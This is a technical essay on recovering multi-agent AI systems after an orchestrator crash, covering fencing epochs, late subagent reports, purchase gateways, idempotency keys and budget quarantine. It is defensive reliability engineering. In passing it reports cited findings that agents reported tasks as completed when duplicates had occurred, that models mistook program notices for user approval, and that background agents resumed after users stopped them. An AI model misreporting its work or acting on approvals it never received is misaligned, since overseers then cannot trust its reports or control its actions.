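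An epoch determines who may act, but not whether B read the documentation correctly. The repository has to accept or reject A's push at once, because an accepted push changes the branch immediately. B's report changes nothing until the new run uses it, so there is time to check it first. Marcus treats code this way, according to its undated documentation. When an agent dies, Marcus gives its task to another agent but keeps the progress the dead agent had committed on its own branch.

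### Four ways to treat B's report

| Choice | What the new run does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Deletes the report and has another subagent, E, research the question | Repeats the work |
| Hold | Stores the report where no model reads it until somebody decides | Someone has to look, or the report ages unread |
| Accept after fresh checks | Tests the report against the current state and then uses it | The checks take time and can miss an error |
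| Adopt | Takes over B while it is still working, so that the report arrives under epoch 8 | Only possible if the new run finds B before it finishes |

Discarding needs the least code, and it is the right default for cheap work. For anything longer, a rough calculation helps. Let R be the time needed to repeat the research, c the time needed to check the report, p the chance that the report is good and passes, q the chance that it is wrong and passes anyway, and L the further loss if the new run builds on a wrong report. Checking beats discarding when

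c + q·L < p·R

If the research takes 25 minutes to repeat, and the check takes 2 minutes and never passes a wrong report, checking saves time on average when the report has more than an 8 percent chance of being good. If a wrong report has a 2 percent chance of passing and a wrong library would cause 500 minutes of rework, the threshold rises to 48 percent. If E is already at work and will finish in 7 minutes, using the old report saves at most 7 minutes, so the threshold is 29 percent even with a perfect check.

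There is a little experimental evidence for judging late work case by case. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* compares ways of handling tool calls that a model formed before the tool changed. After the change, three of the six pending calls would still give private results and three would give public ones. Rejecting every pending call stopped all six. Approving the new version for every call completed all six, including the three with public results. Checking each call against what its approval covered completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. Six calls are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers were testing their own design, but the two blanket rules failed as one would expect "discard everything" and "accept everything" to fail.

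### The tests that decide

B's harness should attach a record of the task, epoch, attempt and starting state to the report, as A's harness does with a push. The new run's harness can then apply four tests.

| Test | What the harness compares | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task still wanted? | The task's current status and wording with what B was given | Hold the report |
| Has another attempt already been accepted? | The task's result field | Hold the report, and never overwrite the result |
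| Does the authority behind it still hold? | The user's current permissions with those B used | Hold the report for a person |
| Have its inputs changed? | The versions B read with the current ones | Check the affected parts again |

The task's name alone does not show whether the task is still wanted, because the new run may have kept the name "payment-library" but changed the question, for example by also requiring Apple Pay support. If the task list raises a revision number whenever the wording changes, and B's report includes the revision B received, the harness can detect a late answer to an old question. E may still find such a report useful as background.

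The inputs take the most work to compare, so they come last. B read the code at version 41, and the replacement wrote version 42 at 10:03. The harness can list the files that changed between those versions and check whether B read any of them. For web pages, B's harness can store a fingerprint of each page's text, then fetch the pages again and compare, which takes far less time than the original research.

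The record should also include tool versions, which are easy to overlook. Suppose B's report recommends creating a repository for test code with a call that specifies only the repository's name. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 of GitHub's tool server for agents both accept that call, but *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* documents that 1.3.0 makes the new repository public, while 1.4.0 makes it private. If B tested the call on 1.4.0 and an operator has since gone back to 1.3.0, following the report exactly would publish the code.

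The authority test concerns the person behind the run. The same developer wanted both runs, so the change from 7 to 8 doesn't affect B's right to have read the project's documents. But if the developer lost access to a confidential contract at 10:10, and B had quoted from it at 09:50, the report should go to a person before any agent uses it. An approval the developer gave the old run also shouldn't cover an action the new run takes because of the report. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* has the same rule for pending calls. Events after the model forms a call can narrow what the call may do, but widening it requires a new call.

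### One accepted result per task

The replacement might accept B's report while E is about to deliver its own. If both count as the answer, half of the subagents may build on one library and half on the other. Each task should therefore have a single place for its result, and the database should fill it once:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT epoch FROM authority
WHERE  role = 'release-orchestrator' AND epoch = 8
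FOR SHARE;
-- no row: ROLLBACK and stop, this run is stale
UPDATE tasks
SET    result = 'reports/payment-library/7-1',
       accepted_by = 8
WHERE  task = 'payment-library'
  AND  revision = 3
  AND  result IS NULL;
-- no row changed: ROLLBACK and hold the report
COMMIT;
```

The replacement's harness runs this transaction after the other tests pass. The transaction checks the epoch of the run that accepts the report. B's epoch and attempt appear only in the file name, to record where the result came from. B cannot accept its own work. If E's report arrives at the same time, only one of the two updates succeeds, just as only one succeeds when rival replacements claim an epoch.

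This favors whichever result passes first, which may not be the better one. If E's report is more thorough, the orchestrator should reopen the task under revision 4 and tell every subagent that relied on B's answer. Replacing the result without telling them would leave them working from a recommendation that no longer appears anywhere.

A claim on a task doesn't do the job of a fencing token. Course slides from UT Austin show a local pattern in which an agent claims a task by creating a directory, which only one agent can do. When the agent finishes, its script moves the directory to a list of completed tasks. But the directory doesn't record which agent created it. Suppose a coordinator clears a silent agent's claim and a second agent takes the task. If the silent agent then resumes and finishes, its script will move the second agent's directory to the completed list while the second agent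 is still working.

### Why the check comes before the model reads the report

A late report has to pass its tests before it enters the orchestrator's context, the text the model receives at each turn, for the same reason that A's harness keeps old commands out of A's conversation. Suppose the harness instead adds B's report at 10:20 and finishes the tests at 10:22. In between, the model may have planned the checkout around the library B recommended and told D to install it. Deleting the report would leave the plan and the instruction in the context. Rewinding the conversation to 10:20 would remove both from the context, along with anything else the orchestrator did in those two minutes, but D would still have its instruction.

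A label such as "from an earlier run, unverified" is weak protection, because when a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, the summary can easily keep the recommendation and lose the label. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) examines a closely related fault, in which coding agents record results from killed processes as confirmed. It notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives such summaries to the model as background in later sessions. An error in one run's context can therefore reach the next run's.

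Labels can still help a little. By July 2026, Anthropic had changed Claude Code's background-task notices to state that no human input had occurred, so that the model would not act on made-up approvals in the conversation. The change suggests that models had sometimes mistaken a program's notice for a person's consent. A late report containing the sentence "the user has approved this library" could cause the same confusion.

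The harness should keep B's report in storage and run the tests in ordinary code first. If it is still unclear whether a changed input matters, a separate model can judge that. The harness gives that model the report and the current task in a fresh context, without tools, and asks for one of a few fixed verdicts. The orchestrator receives the report only if it passes. Otherwise, a one-line notice that a report is on hold is enough.

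The harness should also avoid giving the model the same report twice. A model that reads B's findings at 10:20 and again at 10:40, perhaps reworded, could mistake the second copy for independent support. *Subagent yield handoff* describes how OpenClaw, a program that runs agents and connects them to chat services, handles this as of 25 November 2026. When some of a group's results have already reached the parent agent, OpenClaw sends only the missing ones and refers to the others in one short line.

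### Adopting a subagent that is still running

If the replacement finds B at 10:02, it can take B over instead of waiting for a late report. This requires the old run's harness to have recorded every subagent in the shared database before starting it, because the new run can't adopt a subagent it has no record of. The takeover could go as follows:

1. The replacement's harness contacts B's harness and gets its task, attempt and list of inputs.
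2. It applies the same tests as for a late report. B's inputs matter less at this point because B can still reread them.
3. In one transaction, it confirms that epoch 8 is current and that the task has no other worker, and records B as the worker under epoch 8.
4. It sends B's harness the new epoch and a new credential. B's harness confirms the epoch with the database, stores it and deletes the old credential.
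5. B's harness waits for replies to requests it has already sent with a 7, and then continues with an 8.

The report then arrives at 10:20 under the current epoch. It still has to pass the usual checks, because the code may have changed again after 10:02.

Step 5 can go wrong for subagents that write. If A's push fails at 10:05 because it carried a 7, and the replacement orchestrator adopts A a minute later, A's harness must not resend the same push with an 8. The number would be valid, but the change would still be based on version 41 of the branch. An adopted subagent has to read the current state before its first write. A's conversation also contains the old orchestrator's instructions, so the replacement should tell A what has changed in the plan, or start D afresh if a lot has changed. Whether or not C is adopted, it should not continue its order until someone has found out whether the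 supplier already accepted it.

If B's harness does not answer, the replacement should start E after a short wait and treat anything B sends later as a late report. If both finish, the one-result rule applies.

OpenClaw uses the word "adoption" for a similar step. An agent can pause while its subagents work, and when they finish, OpenClaw continues the paused task under a new run ID. The task keeps its history and original requester but loses the old execution's permissions. A stored run ID or a record of where a message came from can't revive a closed execution, so the continuation needs fresh authority, and approvals or tool replies meant for the old execution don't carry over. A delayed notice from the old execution can't reopen the task either. This is a planned handover within one system, so it doesn't show how well adoption works when the old orchestrator has crashed and the subagent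 is still busy on another machine.

### Letting old work finish but start nothing new

Operators can avoid many late results if they plan the restart. The old run drains, which means that it finishes the work it has started but takes on nothing new. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* defines this precisely for versions of a tool. Each deployed version is an epoch that passes through these states:

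| State | What may happen |
|---|---|
| Advertised | Models can see this version and call it |
| Hidden but valid | New tool lists leave it out, but calls that a model formed earlier can still start |
| Draining | No call may start, and calls already admitted may finish |
| Stale | Nothing may run, and a permitted successor may take over pending calls |

If a call's outcome is uncertain, its epoch keeps draining, even after the call's lease expires, until someone signs a resolution or the service behind the tool commits a newer generation. The successor doesn't take over a tool's calls when the tool is only temporarily unreachable.

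If the orchestrator had not crashed and an operator had planned to replace it at 10:00, the epoch-7 orchestrator would stop assigning tasks then, while A and B carried on. The new run would have to wait for A's last push before sealing the repository, because the repository rejects that push once it has stored an 8. If the resources check task epochs instead, both orchestrators' subagents can write while A and B finish, and the new run can start other tasks immediately.

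The effect of draining depends heavily on the unit of work. For a tool, the unit is one call, which usually ends in seconds or minutes. For B, it could be one tool call or the whole research task. If draining stops new tool calls, B ends quickly with an unfinished report. If B may finish the task, the new run waits for the slowest subagent. With 20 subagents, each equally likely to have anywhere from zero to three hours left, the last one finishes after 3 × 20/21 hours on average, or about 2 hours and 51 minutes.

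When an agent pauses for its subagents, OpenClaw does a small-scale drain. It stops accepting new instructions, lets the tool calls from the current model response finish, and makes no further requests to the model. For a planned restart, a sensible compromise is to give subagents until a deadline, perhaps 30 minutes, to finish their tasks, then seal the resources and treat everything that arrives afterwards as late.

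### OpenClaw after a restart

OpenClaw runs its agents under a central process, the Gateway, which keeps a registry of subagents in a database. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes the rules as they stood on 25 October 2026. If a subagent has no recorded end, the Gateway counts it as active for as long as it can verify who is running it. If it can't verify this, the subagent stops counting as active after two hours, or after its configured time limit plus a short grace period, whichever is longer. This stale-run window governs status lists and limits on simultaneous agents. OpenClaw stresses that these counts don't prove a subagent is alive, and a dead one may count toward its parent's limit until the window ends.

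After the Gateway restarts, interrupted subagents resume in their saved sessions only after the Gateway restores the authority of the person who started the work. It rechecks that person's profile, role, device identity and access grant, along with the current authentication policy, and keeps the original restrictions. The saved record contains no credentials and can't authorize anything by itself. If somebody has revoked the access or changed a shared password, the Gateway keeps the interrupted result for inspection and never continues the work with its own system-level authority. Resumed subagents also investigate tool calls with uncertain outcomes before continuing.

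Once OpenClaw's registry has saved a subagent's interruption and finished the cleanup, OpenClaw rejects later results from that subagent. It also assigns a generation number each time responsibility for collecting a subagent's result passes from one turn of the parent to another. When it recovers, it retires the superseded generations so that only the current one can claim the result. It doesn't automatically resume a subagent whose interruption it has already settled, but an operator can do so manually after checking that the parent hasn't replaced the work.

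OpenClaw also stops trying to deliver a held result after seven days, though the user can still read it unless cleanup has deleted it. It does not promise that each result reaches the parent exactly once across restarts. These rules apply only to what comes back to OpenClaw, so they don't cover a push that an interrupted subagent has already sent to an outside repository.

### Claude Code after a restart

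Claude Code has an experimental feature, off by default, in which one session leads several others called teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* lists the feature's limits as of 24 October 2026. The task list survives when the lead's session is resumed, but teammates that ran inside the lead's process do not come back. Anthropic warns that the lead may try to message teammates that no longer exist, and suggests having it start new ones.

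Those old teammates can't do harm because they stopped when the lead did. The likelier problem is repeated work. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, according to Anthropic, so a finished task can look unfinished after a restart. Anthropic advises users to check whether the work is done before changing the status by hand.

Teammates can also run in separate panes of tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive. Anthropic says a tmux session may persist after the Claude Code session ends, and gives the command for killing it. A teammate left in such a pane could be a stale worker. The task list is named after the lead's session ID, so a resumed lead and a leftover teammate would probably share the list. Claude Code locks a file when a teammate claims a task, which keeps two teammates from claiming the same task at once, but the lock can't distinguish between teammates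 from the old and new runs.

In June 2026, a user of Claude Code 2.1.175 reported a related fault on the project's public issue tracker. A teammate that had completed and reported a set of subtasks received the same assignments again, one after another. The user saw this happen to several unrelated teammates in one session and concluded that the harness was at fault, though this is only one person's account and diagnosis. A harness that checked whether a task already had an accepted result before passing on an assignment would drop such repeats, whatever their cause.

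Claude Code's background sessions, which run without an open terminal, come closer to adoption. As of 25 November 2026, according to Anthropic, when such a session's process stops or restarts, the background subagents and shell commands that Claude started carry over to the next process. Shell commands started by a subagent end with the old process. If a subagent does not resume, the conversation gets a notice that it was carried into the session but not resumed, and the user can ask Claude for the work if it is still needed. A session interrupted by a machine shutdown shows as failed for 48 hours, and a reply restarts it. After that it shows as stopped, and opening it from the list takes a second key press, which serves as a simple check that someone still wants the work.

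The release notes show that Anthropic had to correct some of these details. By July 2026, it had fixed a bug in which background agents started running again after a user had stopped them. On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added a list from which users can reopen a finished subagent and message it, even after a restart. Three days later, it changed how a runner, a program that hosts sessions on a customer's own machines, exits when the server turns it away because newer work has superseded its order. The runner now exits with status 0, the usual code for a normal end, instead of 1, so software that restarts failed programs will leave it alone.

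## Actions that the check cannot stop

The new run can keep B's late report in storage until the report has been tested, but an order takes effect as soon as the supplier accepts it. The supplier accepted C's $500 order at 09:59:58, when epoch 7 was current, so an epoch check by the supplier would not have stopped it. This supplier, like most outside services, doesn't check epochs, so it would also accept an order that C sent after the takeover.

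The table adds two requests that might follow. The middle column assumes that the replacement has sealed the supplier.

| Request | A supplier that checks epochs | C's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| C orders at 09:59:58, epoch 7 | Accepts | Accepts |
| C has no reply and orders again at 10:05, epoch 7 | Refuses | Accepts |
| The replacement finds no confirmation and orders at 10:06, epoch 8 | Accepts | Accepts |

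In the last row, the rightful run makes the mistake. Its epoch is current, so no epoch check will stop it. To avoid the mistake, the run needs a record of what the earlier run tried to buy.

### A gateway in front of the supplier

A gateway is a program that all calls to a resource must pass through, so that it can check them on the resource's behalf. If a gateway holds the supplier's password, C can order only through the gateway. The gateway can then apply the repository's rule for a supplier that doesn't support epochs and refuse C's repeat at 10:05.

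It can also keep the missing record. Each order gets an entry that moves through three states:

| State | When the gateway writes it | What a restart can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Before anything leaves | Nothing has reached the supplier, so cancelling is safe |
| Sending | Just before it forwards the order | The supplier may or may not have the order |
| Completed | After the supplier replies | The order exists, and the entry holds the confirmation |

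The first entry belongs in the same transaction as the epoch check:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE fence SET epoch = 7
WHERE  resource = 'supplier' AND epoch <= 7;
-- no row changed: ROLLBACK and report a stale epoch
INSERT INTO effects (effect, epoch, idem_key, body, state)
VALUES ('order-parts/1', 7, 'k-5e07',
        '{"part": "K-220", "total": 500}', 'intended')
ON CONFLICT (effect) DO NOTHING;
COMMIT;
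-- no row added: return the existing entry and order nothing
```

The gateway forwards the order only after a second transaction has checked the epoch again and moved the entry to "sending". If it forwarded the order before writing the entry, a crash in between would leave an order with no record on the buyer's side. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* uses the same sequence and keeps the first two states separate so that a cleanup job cannot cancel an order that may already have been sent.

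This record lets the replacement see that work on the task has already started. If the supplier's reply was lost between the gateway and C, the entry contains the confirmation. If the reply was lost before it reached the gateway, the entry is marked "sending", and the replacement knows that an order may exist.

As with a stored repository password, the protection disappears if C has any other way to reach the supplier. C could trigger the same action through a web page in a browser, or through a tool that calls a second tool internally. It might also find the company's card number in a file, or email the order to the supplier's sales desk. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) requires every path from an agent's authority to an outside commitment to cross a named gateway, and requires the system to be able to list every handoff along the way. These requirements are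 hard to meet for an agent with a browser, an open network connection and a shell.

A standing order is easy to miss. If C asks for one delivery a month, the gateway approves a single request and the supplier repeats the purchase without a new request. The gateway could refuse recurring orders or count the whole series as one large purchase.

### Requests that have already left

A gateway can also approve an order that the supplier processes after the gateway is sealed. The repository avoids this problem by comparing the epoch and changing the branch in one transaction, but the gateway and the supplier are separate systems. Suppose C sends another order at 10:00:59. The gateway approves and forwards it, the replacement seals the gateway at 10:01:10, and the supplier's overloaded server processes the order at 10:02. Chubby's lock-delay, which withholds a failed client's lock for up to a minute,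 would roughly cover this case, but not an order that sits in the supplier's queue for an hour.

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, works through the same problem. A call starts at time 9 under a lease that ends at 10, stalls, and completes at 11. The design counts the old authority as shut out only in one of two cases:

- The target finishes its running work, stores the new number durably and returns a signed confirmation.
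- The target itself refuses to commit anything after the lease's deadline, less an allowance for clock differences, and the controller waits until the same allowance has passed after the deadline. With a one-second allowance and a deadline of 10:01:00, the target would stop at 10:00:59 and the new run would start after 10:01:01.

Few suppliers are likely to offer either. For the rest, the proxy lists the call as unresolved and blocks anything that conflicts with it until somebody establishes the outcome, or until an operator cuts the target off by killing the machine or revoking its permissions. Revoking C's account with the supplier would stop later requests, but it wouldn't withdraw an order the supplier had already accepted.

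A cooperating supplier could settle the question with a signed receipt. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, the receiving service signs a receipt for each commitment it accepted before the fence. Each receipt names one action, and nobody can extend it to cover another. With a receipt for C's order, the replacement would know that the order was valid and had to be paid for.

### Looking before ordering again

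If the supplier offers neither receipts nor fences, the replacement can check the supplier's list of orders and order again only if C's is missing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts this check in a wrapper around each tool. After an unclear reply, the wrapper reads the outside system and reports that the action happened, that it didn't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. It repeats the action only if the evidence is clear that it didn't happen. The check has to cover the order's details, because an order can exist with the wrong part or a missing address.

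In 300 simulated runs with one small model, the wrapper greatly reduced duplicates, and about as many tasks succeeded. The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the prompt for the other runs told the model to retry without checking. The researchers also say that duplicates can still occur in a small window when the service doesn't accept an idempotency key.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in a sandbox of six simulated services, over 25,930 episodes. When a request had gone through but the reply was lost, frontier models instructed to act exactly once checked first, so they duplicated the request in only 0.5 percent of episodes. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56 percent.

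Li proves that better checking cannot close this gap. Suppose C's order timed out, and the request is either lost for good or stuck in a queue and due to reach the supplier at 10:30. At 10:05 the supplier's list is empty in both cases, so a replacement cannot tell them apart. If it always orders the parts by 10:10 when the request is lost, it must also do so when the request is stuck, and the supplier then receives C's original order as well at 10:30.

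Waiting helps only if somebody knows how long a request can stay in transit. Li drew some of the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. In that distribution, about 13 percent of delays exceed an hour. Even waiting an hour per episode did worse than using idempotency keys with no waiting.

The share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent when a layer between the model and the service automatically resent failed requests without telling the model. A gateway should not resend an order on its own unless the supplier recognizes repeats. The new run can't rely on an old subagent's account either, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate.

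### Keys that have to survive a restart

If C's order carries the idempotency key k-5e07 and a second order arrives with the same key, the supplier returns the first order's confirmation and ships nothing more. This works even if the original is still in a queue, because whichever copy arrives second has no effect.

Li's simulated billing service handles repeated keys the way Stripe, a payment company, does. It returns the original charge if the details are the same and an error if they differ. When Li let every write accept a key, the models used one in 98 percent of episodes and the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In every remaining duplicate, an agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry. When a small program attached the keys, 99 percent of episodes were exactly right.

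None of Li's twelve kinds of fault restarts the agent, but keys are least reliable with language models after a restart. An ordinary program that runs again produces the same request, so a key computed from the request matches. A model writes the request afresh, and *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding on graphics processors can change its output even when its settings remove deliberate randomness. The replacement may word C's order differently and may also give the job to another subagent.

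| Where the key comes from | What changes when the replacement orders at 10:01 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes up a random key | The key | Two orders |
| A hash (short fingerprint) of the request's text | "Deliver to dock 2" becomes "Dock 2, please" | Two orders |
| A hash of the agent, the action, the text and the hour | The agent and the hour | Two orders |
| The gateway's stored entry, but with a newly written request | The text | The supplier reports an error |
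| The gateway's stored entry, key and text together | Nothing | One order |

The key in the third row resembles the one that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues suggest, which includes a time bucket of unstated length. It works while one wrapper is retrying one call. Across a takeover, it can fail just because the hour has changed, as it does between 09:59:58 and 10:01.

The error in the fourth row is useful only if the harness handles it. If the model learns that the key was already used with other details, it may retry with a new key and place the second order. The harness should instead resend the stored request unchanged, without asking the model to rewrite it. If the supplier deletes old keys, resending is safe only until the key is deleted.

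Zheng and colleagues tested the first row. They ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that detected repeat transfers by reference number. The agent transferred $500, crashed on a malformed reply from another service, and resumed from a checkpoint made before the transfer. It then generated a new reference number, so the bank accepted a second $500 transfer.

All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate and none of the ten without one did, so the restore caused the duplicates. The experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, because it covered only ten restored runs of one model on one simulated set-up, with the checkpoint placed just before the payment.

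They also collected issues that users and developers had reported for 12 agent frameworks, at least 45 in all:

| Framework | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again on resume |
| OpenClaw | 6 | Repeated delivery of incoming messages |
| CrewAI | 5 | Agents run twice and resend emails |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after approval |
| Google ADK | 4 | A rewind leaves outside changes in place |
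| Cursor | 4 | An undo reverts other agents' work |
| AutoGen, OpenAI Agents, n8n | 3 each | Repeated steps, calls or charges |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice |
| OpenHands, Vercel AI | 1 each | Repeated commits or tool calls |

The counts are a poor basis for ranking the frameworks, because popular projects attract more reports and some of the issues concern ordinary retries. The more useful finding is that none of the 12 frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect only once. Zheng and colleagues also found that a restore can bring back an approval the agent has already used, so the service that honors approvals has to keep its own record of used approvals.

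Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, logs every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work. The researchers did not implement ACRFence for their evaluation, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge calls. C's order would also be a difficult case, because no response ever arrived for ACRFence to return.

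*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent frameworks often don't record which outside effects they have already released. In its study of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only an estimated 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restore would repeat. For example, a replacement that restores a plan to buy the wrong part could avoid ordering it twice and still have bought the wrong part. A language model classified the runs, so the numbers are approximate.

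### Two paid actions that became three

Idempotency keys don't limit total spending. If C orders parts from one supplier under one key and the replacement buys the same parts elsewhere under another, neither supplier can detect the duplicate. A spending limit should catch it, but *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* shows how a limit that looks reasonable can fail. In its example, a coordinator may allow two paid actions and gives one to each of two workers.

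| Event | Actions the coordinator counts as used or reserved | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| The second worker pays | 1 | 1 |
| The first worker sends a payment, and the reply gets lost | 2 | 1 |
| The coordinator times out, declares the first worker dead and takes its action back | 1 | 1 |
| The second worker gets the returned action and pays again | 2 | 2 |
| The first worker's payment goes through late | 2 | 3 |

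The coordinator never allots more than two actions at once. The refund in the third row is the error, because silence does not prove that nothing happened. In the running example, the replacement would put C's $500 back into the budget and spend it a second time.

The researchers' remedy is to keep an uncertain action charged until there is proof of what happened to it. The budget has six parts, and they always add up to the amount issued:

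available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is moving from one agent to another. Reserved money belongs to an action that hasn't been sent yet, and quarantined money belongs to one that may have been. Committed money has been spent, and forfeited money is what an administrator has given up on recovering. In the table above, the first worker's action would stay in quarantine after the timeout, so the parts would add up to 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The second worker's next request would fail, and at most two payments could happen.

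An order leaves quarantine in one of three ways. A signed receipt moves the actual price to committed and returns the rest, so if the system reserved $500 and the supplier charged $470, $30 becomes available again. Proof that the order never took effect returns the full reservation. An administrator can also forfeit the reservation, after which the money stays unavailable even if it later becomes clear whether the order took effect.

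Raising the epoch does none of these, because a new epoch doesn't show that C's order failed to go through. The fence can help prove that, though. If the replacement asks the supplier for C's order and gets "not found", the order could still arrive a minute later. If the supplier first refuses all further requests from epoch 7 and then reports that it never accepted C's order, the answer is final. The fence therefore has to be in place before the replacement asks, and the receiving service has to enforce it.

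If a service fences, recognizes repeats and answers queries, the money can always come out of quarantine as long as the service responds. If it only issues receipts, a lost receipt can leave the $500 there permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger shows what the buyer has set aside but not what the supplier has done. Cancelling an order the supplier accepted is a separate problem, called compensation, and the agent will still have gone over its limit.

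The design also needs an enforceable maximum price. If the supplier can later add unlimited shipping charges, no reservation by the buyer can guarantee the total.

The researchers tested the design with model checking, in which a program tries every possible order of events in a small model. With two units of budget, two workers and two epochs, the model had 16,592 distinct states, and none broke the rules. When the researchers deliberately added a refund after a timeout, the checker found the flaw within a few steps.

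They also ran two programs with separate databases through ten schedules and killed a process nine times, at points such as just before and just after a database commit. A separate checking program found no violation and again flagged the version with the timeout refund. One schedule tested C's case, in which an order was accepted before the fence and finished after it.

The tests cover small cases and involve no language model, real supplier or payment service. They also don't show how much money would be quarantined in ordinary use, which could decide whether a company would accept the design. The two-program version doesn't cover passing budget between databases, which a large tree of agents would need. The researchers work at Accentrust, a company that develops technology for governing agents, and they haven't published the test code.

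### One confirmation, one order

A budget limits total spending, but with $1,000 available the replacement could still order the same $500 of parts twice. Many systems require a person to confirm each purchase and then issue a single-use token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) shows why this isn't enough. C uses its token and gets no reply. The replacement asks for permission to place the same order and receives a new token, which also works once, so the developer pays for two orders after confirming only one.

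Their system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the confirmation itself. The record is unique for each pair of action and confirmation, so the replacement gets C's existing record back instead of a new permission. A change of agent or session doesn't create another permission, and neither should a change of epoch. The record moves through three states:

1. **Issued.** The developer has confirmed the order and nobody has used the confirmation yet.
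2. **Prepared.** One agent has claimed it. The database allows only one claim and assigns the idempotency key at this point.
3. **Committed.** The supplier has returned a receipt carrying the same key.

CapLease computes the key from the record's identifier, its slot in the permitted number of uses and the tool's name, none of which the model writes. After a restart, a prepared order keeps its key, and the new agent uses that key to retry the order. If the developer wants a second $500 of parts, a new confirmation creates a new record, so no model has to guess whether two similar orders are the same.

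The system still has to recognize when two differently worded requests are for the same action. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool that reduce requests to a standard form, and tested them on 648 pairs. Without the rules, 13.9 percent of the equivalent pairs passed the check as different actions, and with them 0.9 percent did. The rules never gave two different actions the same standard form.

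In 10,152 trials across three model families, agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8 percent of cases. The rate was 58 percent after a lost reply and 24 percent after a handover or restart. Li's rate for lost replies was 0.5 percent, but Li counted duplicates that took effect rather than repeated requests, and tested frontier models instructed to act only once. Single-use tokens let every repeated request through with a new token, whereas CapLease stopped them all.

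Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted processes on 12,000 schedules. No confirmation was used more often than allowed, and there were no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service honored the key. When they removed that support, duplicates returned.

An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records and rules did as well as CapLease, so a team doesn't need CapLease's signed documents and can keep the record in the database that issues the epochs. Either approach depends on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers marked tools that change things as read-only, 97 percent of their security test cases got through.

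Refusing a repeat also leaves the agent without a way to finish. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 after a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when the system also used the reason for the refusal to guide a new plan. For C's order, the system could use the refusal to warn the replacement that the purchase may already exist, give it the key, and forbid a new order. If the supplier doesn't honor keys, the order should stay in the prepared state until a person has called the supplier.

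## A full restart worked through and tested

An orchestrator that takes over after a failure must complete seven steps in sequence. The pseudocode below uses the running example, in which the database that issues the epochs also stores the task list and session history, and all orders go through the supplier gateway.

```python
def restart():
    epoch = claim_epoch("release-orchestrator", new_run_id())  # 1
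    if epoch is None:
        stop("another run has the role")

    for resource in CONFIGURED_RESOURCES:                      # 2
        if seal(resource, epoch) == "higher epoch found":
            stop("replaced")

    tasks = read_open_tasks()                                  # 3
    actions = read_actions()

    alive = {}                                                 # 4
    for worker in workers_listed_in(tasks):
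        alive[worker] = ask_harness(worker, wait_seconds=30)

    for action in actions:                                     # 5
        if action.state == "sending":
            settle(action, epoch)      # or mark "needs a person"

    for task in tasks:                                         # 6
        record(task, decide(task, alive, actions), epoch)

    for task in tasks:                                         # 7
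        if task.decision == "new worker":
            start_subagent(task, epoch)
```

Every write after step 1 carries epoch 8, and the harness stops the run if one fails because its epoch is stale. Ordinary code can do everything through step 5. The model first takes part in step 6, so it never plans from a history that contains an unsettled order.

The list of resources in step 2 comes from configuration, because the old run's memory may be incomplete. If a resource is down, the new run should hold every task that uses it until the seal succeeds. Step 5 skips actions marked "intended". The sealed gateway can no longer send them for epoch 7, so the task's next worker can safely send or cancel them.

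### A, B and C under the procedure

The replacement claims epoch 8 at 10:01:00, seals the code repository and the gateway at 10:01:10, and reads the record. It finds three open tasks and C's order, marked "sending". Suppose that A's machine can reach the repository but not the new orchestrator, and that the supplier recognizes idempotency keys.

| Time | Subagent | Epoch presented | Decision | State left behind |
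|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01:25 | B | 7 | Count B as alive | B is still researching |
| 10:01:30 | C | 7 | Count C as alive, without a confirmation | The order is still marked "sending" |
| 10:01:50 | A | None | Count A as missing after 30 seconds | A may still be editing its own copy |
| 10:02:00 | C's order | 8, from the replacement | Resend the stored request with key k-5e07 | One $500 order, marked "completed" |
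| 10:02:20 | C | 7 | Retire C, since its task is done | C's harness has exited |
| 10:02:20 | B | 7, then 8 | Adopt B | The task list names B as worker under epoch 8 |
| 10:03 | A's task | 8, from D | Start D on the task | D is the only worker who can push for it |
| 10:05 | A | 7 | The repository refuses the push | The branch is unchanged, and A's edits are in `stale/checkout-rework/7-2` |
| 10:20 | B | 8 | Accept the report after the usual tests | The task has one result |

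The old orchestrator also wakes at 10:05. Its lease renewal changes no row, so its harness stops it.

### Swapped steps and a second crash

The replacement can crash as easily as its predecessor did. The next run then claims epoch 9 and starts again from step 1.

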